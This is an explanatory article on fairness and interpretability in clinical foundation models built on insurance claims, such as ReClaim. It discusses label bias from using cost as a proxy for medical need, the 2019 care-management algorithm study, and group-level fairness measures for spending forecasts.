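# Fairness and Interpretability of Clinical Foundation Models in Coverage and Research Decisions

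## How foundation models enter coverage and research decisions

A clinical foundation model is pretrained on the health records or insurance claims of many patients and then adapted to many tasks. A single model can estimate a person's chance of developing diabetes, forecast next year's medical bills, or help researchers find comparable patients for a study of two drugs. Insurers, hospitals and government programs in the United States have long used simpler statistical formulas for these tasks, and the results affect how much money a health plan receives and which patients get a call from a nurse. Foundation models are newer to this work. Fairness here concerns whether a model's errors fall more heavily on some groups of patients than on others. Interpretability concerns whether the people who use a forecast, or are affected by it, can find out what produced it.

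### Claims data and health records

The models learn from two kinds of record. The first is claims data, the records of diagnoses, procedures, drugs and payments created when a doctor, hospital or pharmacy bills an insurer. These records use standard codes, such as E11.9 for type 2 diabetes. They contain no laboratory results, images or doctors' notes, but they cover a person's care across doctors for as long as that person stays enrolled.

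An electronic health record is the chart that a hospital or clinic keeps. It has much more clinical detail than insurance claims, but also more gaps. A patient's visit to a specialist in another hospital system may not appear in the first hospital's chart, so a missing diagnosis can mean that the patient is healthy or that they received care elsewhere. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, cite these gaps as a reason for building on claims. Claims are also useful for coverage decisions because they include what the care cost.

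### One patient's history inside ReClaim

Ma and colleagues, a team based mainly at Yale, described the model ReClaim in May 2026. They drew its training data from MarketScan, a commercial collection of US claims with 43.8 billion records from more than 200 million enrollees. They excluded people with less than 180 days of enrollment, people without drug coverage and children under ten, among others, leaving about 120 million histories. They set aside two groups of one million for testing and trained the model on the remaining 118 million.

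To show how the model stores a history, the team invented a male patient, born in 1974, whose employer plan in Connecticut begins in January 2018. He files no claims for almost three years. In November 2020 he sees a doctor about chest pain. The visit, which includes an electrocardiogram, blood tests and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, costs about $300, and metformin costs another $50. The next summer he is diagnosed with high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. He gets two drugs for the blood pressure, and semaglutide and vitamin D cost about $2,000. In April 2022 he has a short hospital stay for nausea and vomiting, which costs about $4,000.

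Each of these items becomes one or more tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of about 20,900 entries. The diabetes code splits into two tokens, E11 and 9. The software records drugs by their active ingredients. Other tokens mark the type of plan, the state, the start of a calendar year and the number of months since the last event. For payments, the software adds up each month's bills of one type, rounds the sum to one significant digit and writes that digit followed by the exponent of ten. A sum of $300 is 3 × 10², so its token is 32, and the $2,000 pharmacy bill becomes 23. This is precise enough for small bills but rather coarse for large ones, since a month of hospital care at $15,000 produces the same token as one at $24,000.

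This format keeps the order of events, which older methods mostly discard. *Neural Marked Point Processes for Health Insurance Claims* (Flonner, 2026) gives a simple example of why the order is worth keeping. An annual claim count can be the same for someone who has several outpatient visits soon after a hospital admission and someone whose visits are spread over months.

ReClaim is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, trained to predict the next token. Given the man's history up to some point, it assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by maximizing the sum over all positions t of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. No one has to label the data. The network also learns to condense a history into an embedding, a list of numbers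 that summarizes the patient for use by other software. Ma and colleagues built three versions, with 140 million, 700 million and 1.7 billion weights.

Suppose an insurer has this man's claims through December 2021 and wants to estimate his spending for 2022. The model picks the next token at random, in proportion to its probabilities, adds it to the history, and repeats until it has simulated the whole year. One run might include two clinic visits and some refills, while another might include a heart attack. ReClaim generates 20 such futures for each person, and the team combines the cost tokens for the coming year into a spending estimate. The pretrained model does this without being trained specifically to predict spending. A second training stage, on 100,000 histories, covered only disease onset.

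Sahu, Marriott and colleagues had already trained a similar model at the company GenHealth.ai, which they described in *Introducing the Large Medical Model* (2024). They trained it on the claims of 140 million patients and averaged 64 simulated futures per person. Its closest counterpart for health records comes from Epic, the largest US vendor of record software. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained that model, first called Comet and now Curiosity, on the records of 118 million patients and described it in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025).

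### How accurate the spending forecasts are

R-squared is the usual headline number. It is the share of the variation in people's actual spending that the forecasts account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is person i's actual cost, ŷᵢ is the forecast cost, and ȳ is the average cost. Perfect forecasts score 1, forecasting the average cost for everyone scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Because the formula squares each error, one miss of $100,000 counts as much as 10,000 misses of $1,000, so a few very expensive patients can dominate the result. Mean absolute error is easier to picture because it is the average size of the miss in dollars, whether too high or too low.

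For a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone will cost more than $30,000, two other measures apply. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true.

Ma and colleagues compared ReClaim with LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. They ran one test on data through 2022 and another on outcomes from 2023 onward. In the second test, they gave the models only earlier history.

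| Measure | LightGBM, 2008–2022 | ReClaim, 2008–2022 | LightGBM, from 2023 | ReClaim, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Mean absolute error | $5,871 | $4,982 | $7,881 | $7,293 |
| Recall, people over $30,000 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Precision, people over $30,000 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

ReClaim predicts better in every row. The two periods are harder to compare because R-squared depends on how much spending varies among the people in the test. Both models had larger dollar errors and a higher R-squared in the later period, which suggests that spending varied more in that group.

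In the study population, about 4.4% of people had costs above the $30,000 line, which would be 4,400 people in a plan with 100,000 members. At the accuracy of the first test, ReClaim would flag about 1,600 of them and miss about 2,800. It would also flag about 900 people who end up below the line. ReClaim does better than LightGBM, which would find about 110 fewer of the true cases and raise more false alarms, but it still misses most of the people who go on to have very high costs. In the later test, it missed about 54% of them.

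The effect of a miss depends on how the flag is used. If the flag is the only way into a program that assigns a nurse to help with appointments and drugs, the program never contacts the 2,800 people the model missed. No model could have found some of them, because a claims history can't predict events like a car crash. Consistent with this, ReClaim was weaker on hospital spending than on pharmacy spending. Others may have few past claims because they seldom saw a doctor. A single recall figure for the whole population doesn't separate these two groups.

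It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the foundation model itself. LightGBM was trained on a random sample of 5 million people and ReClaim on 118 million, and the team gives no result for LightGBM on the full data. LightGBM received only demographics, counts of diagnosis and drug codes, and last year's total spending, whereas ReClaim also had procedures, plan details, the order of events and individual payments. However, LightGBM was trained specifically to predict spending and ReClaim was not, which makes the result more impressive than the raw gap. Model size seems to explain little of the improvement, since the smallest ReClaim already reached an R-squared of 0.34 in the first test and 0.43 in the second. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, likewise found that bigger models stopped helping on some tasks, though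 their model predicted diseases and prescriptions, not spending.

The margin was narrower in the earlier GenHealth.ai study, where Sahu and colleagues reported an R-squared of 25.3%, against 24.8% for the best commercial risk score. They also reported a 14% lower mean absolute error relative to average cost. The commercial scores came from a 2016 actuarial study of different patients in 2012 and 2013, so the half-point difference in R-squared is little evidence that the model predicts better. Its errors for individual members were still large, averaging 78% of the mean cost of $6,097 per member.

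None of these measures establishes calibration, which means that predicted risks or amounts match what later happens. If a model forecasts $8,000 each for a thousand people, they should cost about $8,000 on average. When Sahu and colleagues applied the federal formula for individual and small-group plans to commercially insured patients, its R-squared was −0.34, worse than predicting the average cost for everyone. Yet the squared correlation between its predictions and actual costs was 0.13. The formula had some success in ranking people by cost but got the dollar amounts wrong for this population, and a simple rescaling would have raised its R-squared to 0.13.

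Ma and colleagues publish no calibration figures for ReClaim's spending forecasts. Waxler and colleagues show good calibration for Epic's largest model when it predicts the number of office, emergency and hospital visits in a year, not spending. Most results for disease prediction are given as AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who develops the disease above one who does not. Random ranking scores 50%. ReClaim averaged 75.6% across 1,208 diseases, and LightGBM averaged 66.3%. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a model can have a high AUC even if every probability it gives is far off.

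### The decisions a forecast can feed

The first is payment to health plans. Medicare pays private insurers for each member they enroll, and risk adjustment sets the amount according to the member's predicted cost. Since 2004, Medicare has predicted that cost with the Hierarchical Condition Category formula, a linear model built on diagnoses. There is no documented case of a public program paying plans based on a foundation model's forecast. Private pricing is further along, according to the companies selling the models. Prealize Health, a company founded in partnership with Stanford, markets a claims foundation model called MetisAI for setting employers' premiums and for stop-loss insurance, which protects an employer against very large bills. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes how insurers could connect such models to pricing and reserves, though mainly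 for property and casualty insurance.

A payment system can tolerate large errors in predicting individuals' costs because they tend to cancel out across a large membership. But if the model underestimates costs for most people in a group, the errors do not cancel out. A plan that enrolls many people from that group then loses money and has a reason to avoid them. Calibration within groups therefore matters more here than raising R-squared by a few points.

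The evidence that foundation models are already in use is strongest for selecting people for extra care. A health plan ranks its members by forecast cost or risk and offers those at the top of the list a care manager. According to a talk announcement, the Gold Lab Foundation's *Powering Proactive Healthcare*, health plans and providers have built MetisAI into their work to find members whose risk is rising. This is the developer's account, and the announcement gives no results. Epic's model, Curiosity, is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, twenty healthcare organizations were working to validate it, and Epic planned to build it into its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic has said that each use will go through its own evaluation before it becomes part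 of daily work.

Benefit design means deciding which services a plan covers, for whom, and how much the patient pays. Using foundation models for this is still a proposal. In *Can a Generative Patient Journey Foundation Model Alleviate the Burden of Cancer Screening?*, Lau, Alipour and colleagues trained a model on the records of 1.4 million patients from the health-data company Truveta. They explored whether its predictions could help decide when to prioritize screening, and so spare people unnecessary procedures. An insurer could apply the same idea to its coverage rules.

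A forecast alone is not enough to set a coverage rule safely. It extends the patterns of care in the training data, and a new coverage rule changes those patterns. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) notes that medical foundation models can predict outcomes but generally do not model how a patient's condition would change under a particular intervention. For example, a low forecast risk of cancer among people who have regular screening is a poor reason to stop covering it, because the screening may be keeping their risk low.

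An insurer may also review a single request, as in prior authorization, where it decides before treatment whether to pay. Vendors are building models for related tasks. Liquid AI's *Claims Foundation Model for Medicare* is a demonstration that uses a public Medicare dataset to predict hospital admissions and check claims from one pass over a person's history. It is offered to insurers, but no deployment is on record. Fierce Healthcare also described real-time authorization checks at four health systems that use Epic. These run through a standard data connection to the insurer, and the article does not link them to Curiosity.

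A spending forecast would be a weak basis for a coverage decision. An average error of $5,000 to $7,000 is large compared with the price of many treatments under review. More importantly, predicting what someone will cost next year doesn't show whether the treatment would help them.

The remaining use is research, which is the best documented in published work, though mostly through demonstrations. Ma and colleagues used ReClaim's embeddings to match patients in a comparison of diabetes drugs. TechTarget reported that researchers gained access to Curiosity in a virtual laboratory in February 2026, and a Yale group has since tested it on 3,000 patients sent home from emergency departments with abdominal pain. Research use can affect coverage even if no insurer runs the model. If an embedding changes which patients a study compares, it can change the study's conclusion, and insurers consider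 such conclusions when they decide what to cover.

### Which groups the ReClaim results cover

Ma and colleagues break down their disease predictions by age and sex. The average AUC was 76.0% for women and 74.7% for men. It peaked at 77.6% for people in their fifties and fell to 66.3% for those in their nineties. They break down spending predictions by type of bill and by payer (Medicaid versus commercial and Medicare-supplement plans). ReClaim beat LightGBM in both payer groups, by a wider margin in Medicaid. The payer results measure how well the models sort people into cost bands and flag the most expensive. They do not show whether the dollar forecasts run too high or too low for Medicaid members, which is information needed to set payments.

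MarketScan provides no race or ethnicity data, so the ReClaim team collected sex and year of birth, according to the study's supplement. *Pediatric vaccination in pharmacies is not associated with delayed well-child visits*, which used the commercial part of the data, reports the same gap and adds that county and zip code are missing too. Analysts therefore can't use the usual workaround of estimating race partly from where people live. Although the model never receives race as an input, it still learns from codes and payments that reflect any racial differences in who gets care and what that care costs. No one can measure the effect with these data alone.

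Other claims data allow such a test. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* used self-reported race to compare nearly two million Black and White Medicaid enrollees in three states. The race field was blank for 7.2% to 24.6% of people, depending on the state, so an audit would still have to deal with missing answers.

Some people are missing from the training data. MarketScan's commercial and Medicare files cover people with employer-based insurance. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, a drug-safety study that used these files, notes that they do not represent the nation. Medicaid adds about 29 million people to ReClaim's source data, compared with 166 million in the commercial file. Uninsured people do not appear. The ReClaim team also removed people who have both Medicaid and Medicare, and its 180-day minimum excludes people whose coverage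 was brief. The accuracy figures do not directly measure how well the model works for any of these missing groups.

Ma and colleagues leave fairness and interpretability to future work, but they warn that a spending forecast may reflect a plan's prices and its members' access to care as well as their health. Two equally sick people can then receive different forecasts because their plans paid for different amounts of care.

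## Why past spending is a poor measure of medical need

Hospitals and insurers that offer extra care want to find the patients who need it most, but many of the risk scores they use predict cost instead. This is a result of label choice, the decision about which recorded quantity a model learns to predict. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer explained that cost is appealing because it sums up many kinds of need in one number, is available in many data sets, and doesn't need to be cleaned first.

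### How an illness becomes a bill

A model trained on past spending can learn from someone's illness only if that person reaches care and the doctor or hospital bills the insurer. Reaching care can require a nearby doctor, time off work, transport and money for a copayment. If some people have more trouble getting care than others who are equally ill, their bills will be lower, and an accurate model will predict lower costs for them.

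Suppose two women, Ana and Beth, both have type 2 diabetes and the same degree of kidney disease. Ana lives near a kidney specialist. Over the next year she has four specialist visits, regular blood tests and a new drug, and her care costs $9,000. Beth's nearest specialist is three hours away, and she can't take the day off. She sees her family doctor twice and refills her old prescriptions, and her care costs $2,500.

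Suppose a model could forecast both amounts to the dollar, so that its R-squared was 1. If a care program filled its only place by forecast cost, Ana would get it. Beth is just as ill, and a nurse could have helped her arrange to see a specialist. A better forecast can't fix this, because the forecast is already perfect. Beth's costs might overtake Ana's in a later year if her kidneys fail and she needs dialysis, but by then it would be too late for the program to prevent the kidney failure. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus made the general point that treatment people can't get is, by definition, cheaper.

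The developer of a conventional model picks the label before training. ReClaim's pretraining covers every type of token, so someone can choose later what to count in the simulated futures. Beth's 20 futures would contain diagnoses and hospital stays as well as costs, and an analyst could rank her by any of them.

### The 2019 study of a care-management algorithm

The best-known evidence concerns a commercial risk score, not a foundation model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its use at a large academic hospital, which ran a program that gave patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. To identify candidates, the software used one year of claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were automatically put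 forward for the program. Primary care doctors got a prompt to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare. Because the team had the scores, claims and health records, it could compare each score with the patient's later costs and health.

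The software predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores it cost $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, poorer kidney function and more severe anemia.

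Care for Black patients cost more on average than care for White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because Black patients were sicker. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less. Their costs were lower for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if care often came late. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that socioeconomic status and access to insurance are central to racial gaps in US health spending. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap at this hospital, so other barriers must matter too. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, competing demands from jobs and children, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

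The team ran a simulation to measure how much this affected selection. They compared the White patient just above the cutoff with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

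Writers often misread that result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, states that changing the label from cost to illness caused the rise to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that used each patient's race and actual illness in the year being predicted, without retraining any model. No one has those illness figures when choosing patients. The simulation measures how large the gap was, and a new label would not necessarily close it.

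Obermeyer and colleagues tested new labels in a separate experiment. They trained three models in the same way, without race as an input, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

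| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions captured less of the total cost than the model trained on cost, but almost as much of the avoidable cost.

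Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had picked the same number of patients from each score band at random, the share would have been 18.3%. If they had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band, it would have been 26.9%. Human review was therefore a weak safeguard here, perhaps because doctors mostly considered patients the score had already flagged.

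### Replication and later criticism

The most direct replication came from the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the White patients, so the original result is unlikely to be specific to one hospital. The company and the researchers then kept the same predictors and training process but trained the algorithm to predict an index of cost and health instead of cost alone. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

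Later work has mostly asked what to do about label bias, often using a synthetic data set that Obermeyer and colleagues released. One criticism is that illness counts have a similar flaw to costs, since a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) tests this by comparing a diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses with a fuller measure that also counts people whose blood tests show the disease. The model underestimated risk in every group, and most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it had race and ethnicity as inputs. If the same was true at the hospital, counting diagnoses would have understated how ill the Black patients were. The laboratory results partly protect against this problem, but a patient also has to reach a clinic to have a blood test.

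ReClaim's disease predictions have this weakness too, because Ma and colleagues define the onset of a disease as the first appearance of its code in a person's claims. For someone who rarely sees a doctor, a low predicted risk of diabetes may partly reflect a low chance of being diagnosed, even if they have the disease.

Adding predictors to a model trained on cost can make it worse at identifying medical need. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trains simple and complex models on future cost, then checks how well each one finds patients who will have at least three chronic diseases. It concludes that leaving out some predictors can improve both accuracy and equity when cost is the only label available. A detailed history contains information about access to care as well as illness, and both help predict cost. This is a concern for foundation models, which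 take in as much of the record as possible, though the study did not test one.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give the problem a formal definition. Let C* be the best possible forecast of the recorded label, made with full knowledge of the patient's group. The label is biased if, for two groups a and b,

E[need | C*, group a] ≠ E[need | C*, group b]

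The same cost forecast corresponds to different average levels of need in different groups, even when the forecast is as accurate as possible. A developer can therefore make a model fairer in predicting cost, for instance by fitting a separate model for each group, while making it less fair with respect to need. An audit that checks only recorded cost would miss this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise argues that a standard check of predictive validity would have approved the hospital's algorithm.

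A developer can compare several labels before building a large model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool called AEquity, which measures how readily a model can learn each label for each group. Its developers tried it on a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, with the same three labels as in the table above. They report that this sample was large enough to identify the least biased label. However, a developer using such a tool can only choose among the labels in the data, all of which may depend on access to care.

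### Other distortions in claims data

Unequal access is one of several reasons why a patient's medical bills can be a poor measure of their health. Ma and colleagues caution that coding habits and financial incentives shape claims because claims exist for billing. The researchers do not measure how much this affects ReClaim, but its handling of payments shows where each distortion could enter the model.

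ReClaim simulates a month of care by generating the type of visit first, then the diagnoses and procedures, and finally the cost token, so it can't add spending without first simulating a visit. If someone's history is mostly long gaps between visits, the model is likely to generate more gaps and therefore forecast low spending, whatever the reason for the gaps.

Negotiated prices directly affect the cost token. ReClaim uses the gross payment, which is the amount after the insurer's fee schedule and discounts are applied. Suppose one insurer pays $600 for a scan and another pays $1,600 for the same scan. If there are no other bills of that type in the month, the first patient's token is 62 and the second's is 23, even though their health is the same. The model also has tokens for the state and the type of plan, so it can learn where care is expensive. That makes its dollar forecasts more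 accurate, but a ranking of patients by those forecasts partly reflects prices.

Some plans pay doctors a fixed amount per patient instead of a fee per visit, which is called capitation. A claim for such a visit may show no payment, and ReClaim converts a payment of zero into the token 0. The model has a marker for capitated coverage, which may help it process the zeros correctly, but the marker does not show what the care would have cost elsewhere.

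**Plan design** affects recorded spending mainly by leading people to skip care. A high deductible does not lower the payment recorded in the token for a scan, because gross payment includes the patient's share. But a person who would have to pay the full $1,600 may skip the scan, and then no token is recorded.

**Coding for payment** changes which diagnoses are recorded. When a health plan earns more for members with certain conditions, it has a reason to record those conditions as often as possible. Bergquist, Layton and colleagues (2019), in *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods*, warn that adding more diagnoses to a payment formula can encourage this practice, called upcoding. In ReClaim, each extra code becomes an extra token that can make the person look sicker. If doctors start attaching a code to mild cases, the average spending that follows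 it also goes down, and a model trained on those claims may then predict too little spending for people with severe disease. Replacing cost with a count of diagnoses as the label calls for caution too, because upcoding would then inflate the label itself.

When uninsured people gain coverage, ReClaim also has no record of what came before, only a token for the start of enrollment. A 55-year-old who went years without treatment can have the same short history as a healthy one who has just changed employers. The model may underestimate spending for the untreated person, who now has years of postponed care to catch up on.

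### When cost is the right target

Insurers sometimes need to predict cost because they have to pay bills. If a hospital doubled its prices while everyone's health stayed the same, the insurer's budget should go up, but no patient should move up the list for a nurse.

Cost is the right label for budgeting, setting premiums and stop-loss insurance. An insurer that set aside money according to how ill its members were, and ignored prices and how much care they use, would set aside the wrong amount.

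The case against using cost is less clear for care management programs, which are partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable for that reason. They also point out that the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase spending on primary care and home health services, so the relevant savings are in avoidable costs. On that measure, the model trained on total cost had almost no advantage over the one trained on illness (18.7% against 18.2%), and the model trained on avoidable cost beat both. Even a hospital that cared only about saving money would therefore have little reason to use total cost. None of these labels measures how much a patient would gain from the program, which is what a hospital would ideally want to know.

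In benefit design, a cost forecast can estimate how a new rule would change the budget if people kept using care as they do now. It is poor evidence of how much people need a service, because low past use may mean that they couldn't get it. In research, cost is a proper outcome for a study of which drug is cheaper for insurers. But if a study uses cost to measure how ill patients were before treatment, people with poor access to care will look healthier than they were.

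Payments to health plans have to cover members' likely costs, but they also influence how much care plans provide. Bergquist and colleagues give an extreme example in which insurers lose money on people with cancer, so they restrict care until each patient costs only $1,000. A payment formula fitted to those claims would set low payments for cancer. Insurers would still have no reason to provide more care, and the next year's data would show the same low spending.

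### Changing the spending data before training

Bergquist and colleagues describe this loop with two equations, where X is spending on care and R is the set of payments to plans:

X = f(R) and R = g(X)

The function f describes how plans, doctors and patients respond to payments, and g is the formula that turns spending data into payments. Reformers usually change g, for example by adding diagnoses to it. Bergquist and colleagues instead change the data that go into g to reflect the spending a regulator wants to see.

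They tried this on 1.5 million people in traditional Medicare, using a linear formula close to the one Medicare used to pay private plans. It predicted 2011 spending from age, sex, diagnoses and a few other facts from 2010. Initially, it underpaid for people with mental illness by an average of $607 each. The team then raised the recorded 2011 spending of everyone in that group by 10% and refitted the formula, holding total payments fixed so that the extra money came from everyone else. The table shows net compensation, which is average predicted spending minus average actual spending. A negative number means plans lose money on the group.

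| Group | Original formula | After the 10% increase |
|---|---|---|
| Mental illness and another major chronic condition | −$1,026 | −$257 |
| Mental illness only | $415 | $748 |
| Several chronic conditions, no mental illness | −$32 | $29 |
| Diabetes only | $677 | $426 |
| Heart disease only | −$101 | −$214 |
| Cancer only | $217 | −$2 |
| None of these conditions | $273 | −$56 |

The change removed the average underpayment for mental illness and brought the over- or underpayment for most groups closer to zero. R-squared fell only from 11.38% to 11.32%. By comparison, adding three more mental health diagnoses to the formula reduced the largest underpayment only to $789. But under the change, plans would lose more on people with heart disease alone and be overpaid even more for people with only a mental illness.

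A second test, on neighborhood income, was less successful. After adjustment for health, people in lower-income zip codes received $162 less care per person than people in higher-income ones. Raising their recorded spending by 10% increased the average payment for them by only $25, from $10,055 to $10,080, because the formula had no variable for neighborhood income and so could not direct most of the increase to them. Adding such a variable without changing the data lowered the payment to $9,928, exactly what these patients had cost, because the formula then reflected the smaller amount of care they received.

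Doing both raised the payment to $10,922. The payment for higher-income areas hardly changed, and the published averages imply that total payments rose by about 6%. Part of the increase to $10,922 therefore came from higher total payments, not from a shift between groups.

These are simulations of payments. Bergquist and colleagues assume that plans would provide more care if paid more, but they did not observe any plan doing so. They chose the 10% figure arbitrarily and acknowledge that the right level of spending is often unknown. Still, they point out that machine learning may predict observed spending more accurately but will not correct what is wrong with that spending, and this applies directly to foundation models.

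Using their method in a model like ReClaim would take some care. In the Medicare formula, spending is only the outcome, whereas ReClaim's cost tokens are also part of its input history. If a developer raised every payment for a group before pretraining, the model would learn from inflated histories but receive ordinary ones in use. Rounding would also make the increases uneven. A 10% increase takes a $2,000 bill to $2,200, which has the same token as before, but it takes a $2,400 bill to $2,640, which has the token for $3,000. It would probably be simpler to leave pretraining unchanged and add a second training stage in which the model learns to predict an adjusted annual total.

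## Fairness criteria for spending forecasts and yes-or-no flags

Health economists apply several measures to dollar forecasts, including net compensation, which Bergquist and colleagues used to judge their revised Medicare formula. Computer scientists have mostly studied yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and have developed separate criteria for them. Evaluating clinical foundation models requires both kinds of measures, because one model can forecast a person's spending and also flag that person as high cost.

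### Measuring the gap in a spending forecast

In *Fair regression for health care spending*, Zink and Rose (2020) set out four measures of whether a payment formula is fair to a group, such as people with a mental health diagnosis. All four start from the error in each forecast. As before, yᵢ is person i's actual spending and ŷᵢ is the forecast.

Net compensation is the average error among the n people in group g:

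NC(g) = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

The mean residual difference compares that figure with the one for everyone outside the group:

MRD = NC(g) − NC(everyone else)

The predictive ratio divides the group's total forecast spending by its total actual spending:

PR(g) = Σ ŷᵢ / Σ yᵢ

The last measure is the covariance between group membership and error, Cov(A, y − ŷ), where A is 1 for people in the group and 0 for others. It is zero when the average error is the same inside and outside the group. The error is actual minus forecast spending, the reverse of net compensation, so a positive covariance means the formula favors people outside the group.

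Suppose a plan has 1,000 enrollees, of whom 200 have a mental health diagnosis.

| | Mental health diagnosis | No such diagnosis | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Mean actual spending | $10,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Mean forecast | $8,000 | $5,500 | $6,000 |
| Net compensation | −$2,000 | +$500 | $0 |
| Predictive ratio | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The mean residual difference is −$2,000 − $500 = −$2,500. The covariance is the average of A × (y − ŷ) over all enrollees, minus the average of A times the average error. Only the 200 people with a diagnosis contribute to the first term, which is 200 × 2,000 / 1,000 = 400. The second term is 0.2 × 0 = 0, so the covariance is 400.

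Total payments to the plan equal its costs, at $6 million, so a regulator who checked only the total would find nothing wrong. But the plan loses $400,000 on people with a mental health diagnosis and gains $400,000 on the others. A competitor that enrolled only people without such a diagnosis would make $500 on each. Zink and Rose cite evidence that insurers respond to such gaps by changing which drugs, services and doctors they cover to make their plans less appealing to people in underpaid groups.

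The figures in the example are close to real ones. Zink and Rose fitted a standard payment formula to 100,000 people from MarketScan, the commercial claims collection that ReClaim also uses. Net compensation was −$1,872 for people with mental health or substance use disorders and +$293 for everyone else. The predictive ratios were 0.837 and 1.050, respectively, and the covariance was 256. One likely reason for the gap is that the formula's mental health categories covered only 2.6% of the sample, while 13.8% had a relevant diagnosis.

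Closing the gap in the example would barely change R-squared. Correcting both group averages would lower the mean squared error by 0.2 × 2,000² + 0.8 × 500² = 1,000,000. In a Medicare sample analyzed in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025), spending had a standard deviation of $18,581, or a variance of about 345 million. With that variance, the correction would raise R-squared by only 0.3 percentage points. Van de Ven and van Kleef (2024) similarly argue, in *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research*, that we often can't tell whether a formula with an R-squared of 0.30 removes more of insurers' predictable profits and losses than one with 0.20.

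### Choosing among the four measures

When total payments balance, all four measures follow from the same gap and differ mostly in scale. If the group is a share p of all enrollees, the mean residual difference is NC(g) / (1 − p) and the covariance is −p × NC(g).

Net compensation shows how many dollars a plan gains or loses per person, the amount that matters for its incentives. The predictive ratio shows how large the error is relative to the cost of care. A $2,000 shortfall is 20% of costs for the group in the example but would be about 2% for patients on dialysis, whose care cost Medicare an average of $89,882 in 2019 (CMS, 2024). The covariance also depends on the size of the group, so it can be small even when a plan loses a large amount on each person with a rare disease. If only 10 of the 1,000 enrollees had a mental health diagnosis and the mean residual difference were still −$2,500,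 the covariance would fall from 400 to about 25.

If total payments do not balance, the mean residual difference and the covariance can both mislead. A formula that underpays plans by $500 for every enrollee still scores zero on both. Reporting net compensation separately for each group is safer.

Studies define the predictive ratio differently, so readers need to check the definition before comparing results. MedPAC (2020), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, divides predicted costs by actual costs, so a ratio below 1.0 means that the formula predicts too little. *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators* (2020) divides observed spending by predicted spending, so underprediction gives a ratio above 1.0. The group in the example has a ratio of 0.80 under MedPAC's definition and 1.25 under the other.

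A regulator with many groups to watch may want a single number. *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* (2017) proposes adding up the absolute gaps, each weighted by the group's share of the population:

Σ s_g × |r_g − c_g|

Here s_g is the group's share, r_g is the plan's average revenue for a member of the group, and c_g is the average cost. In the example, this comes to 0.2 × $2,000 + 0.8 × $500 = $800 per enrollee. The groups must not overlap, so people with both diabetes and depression need a separate group.

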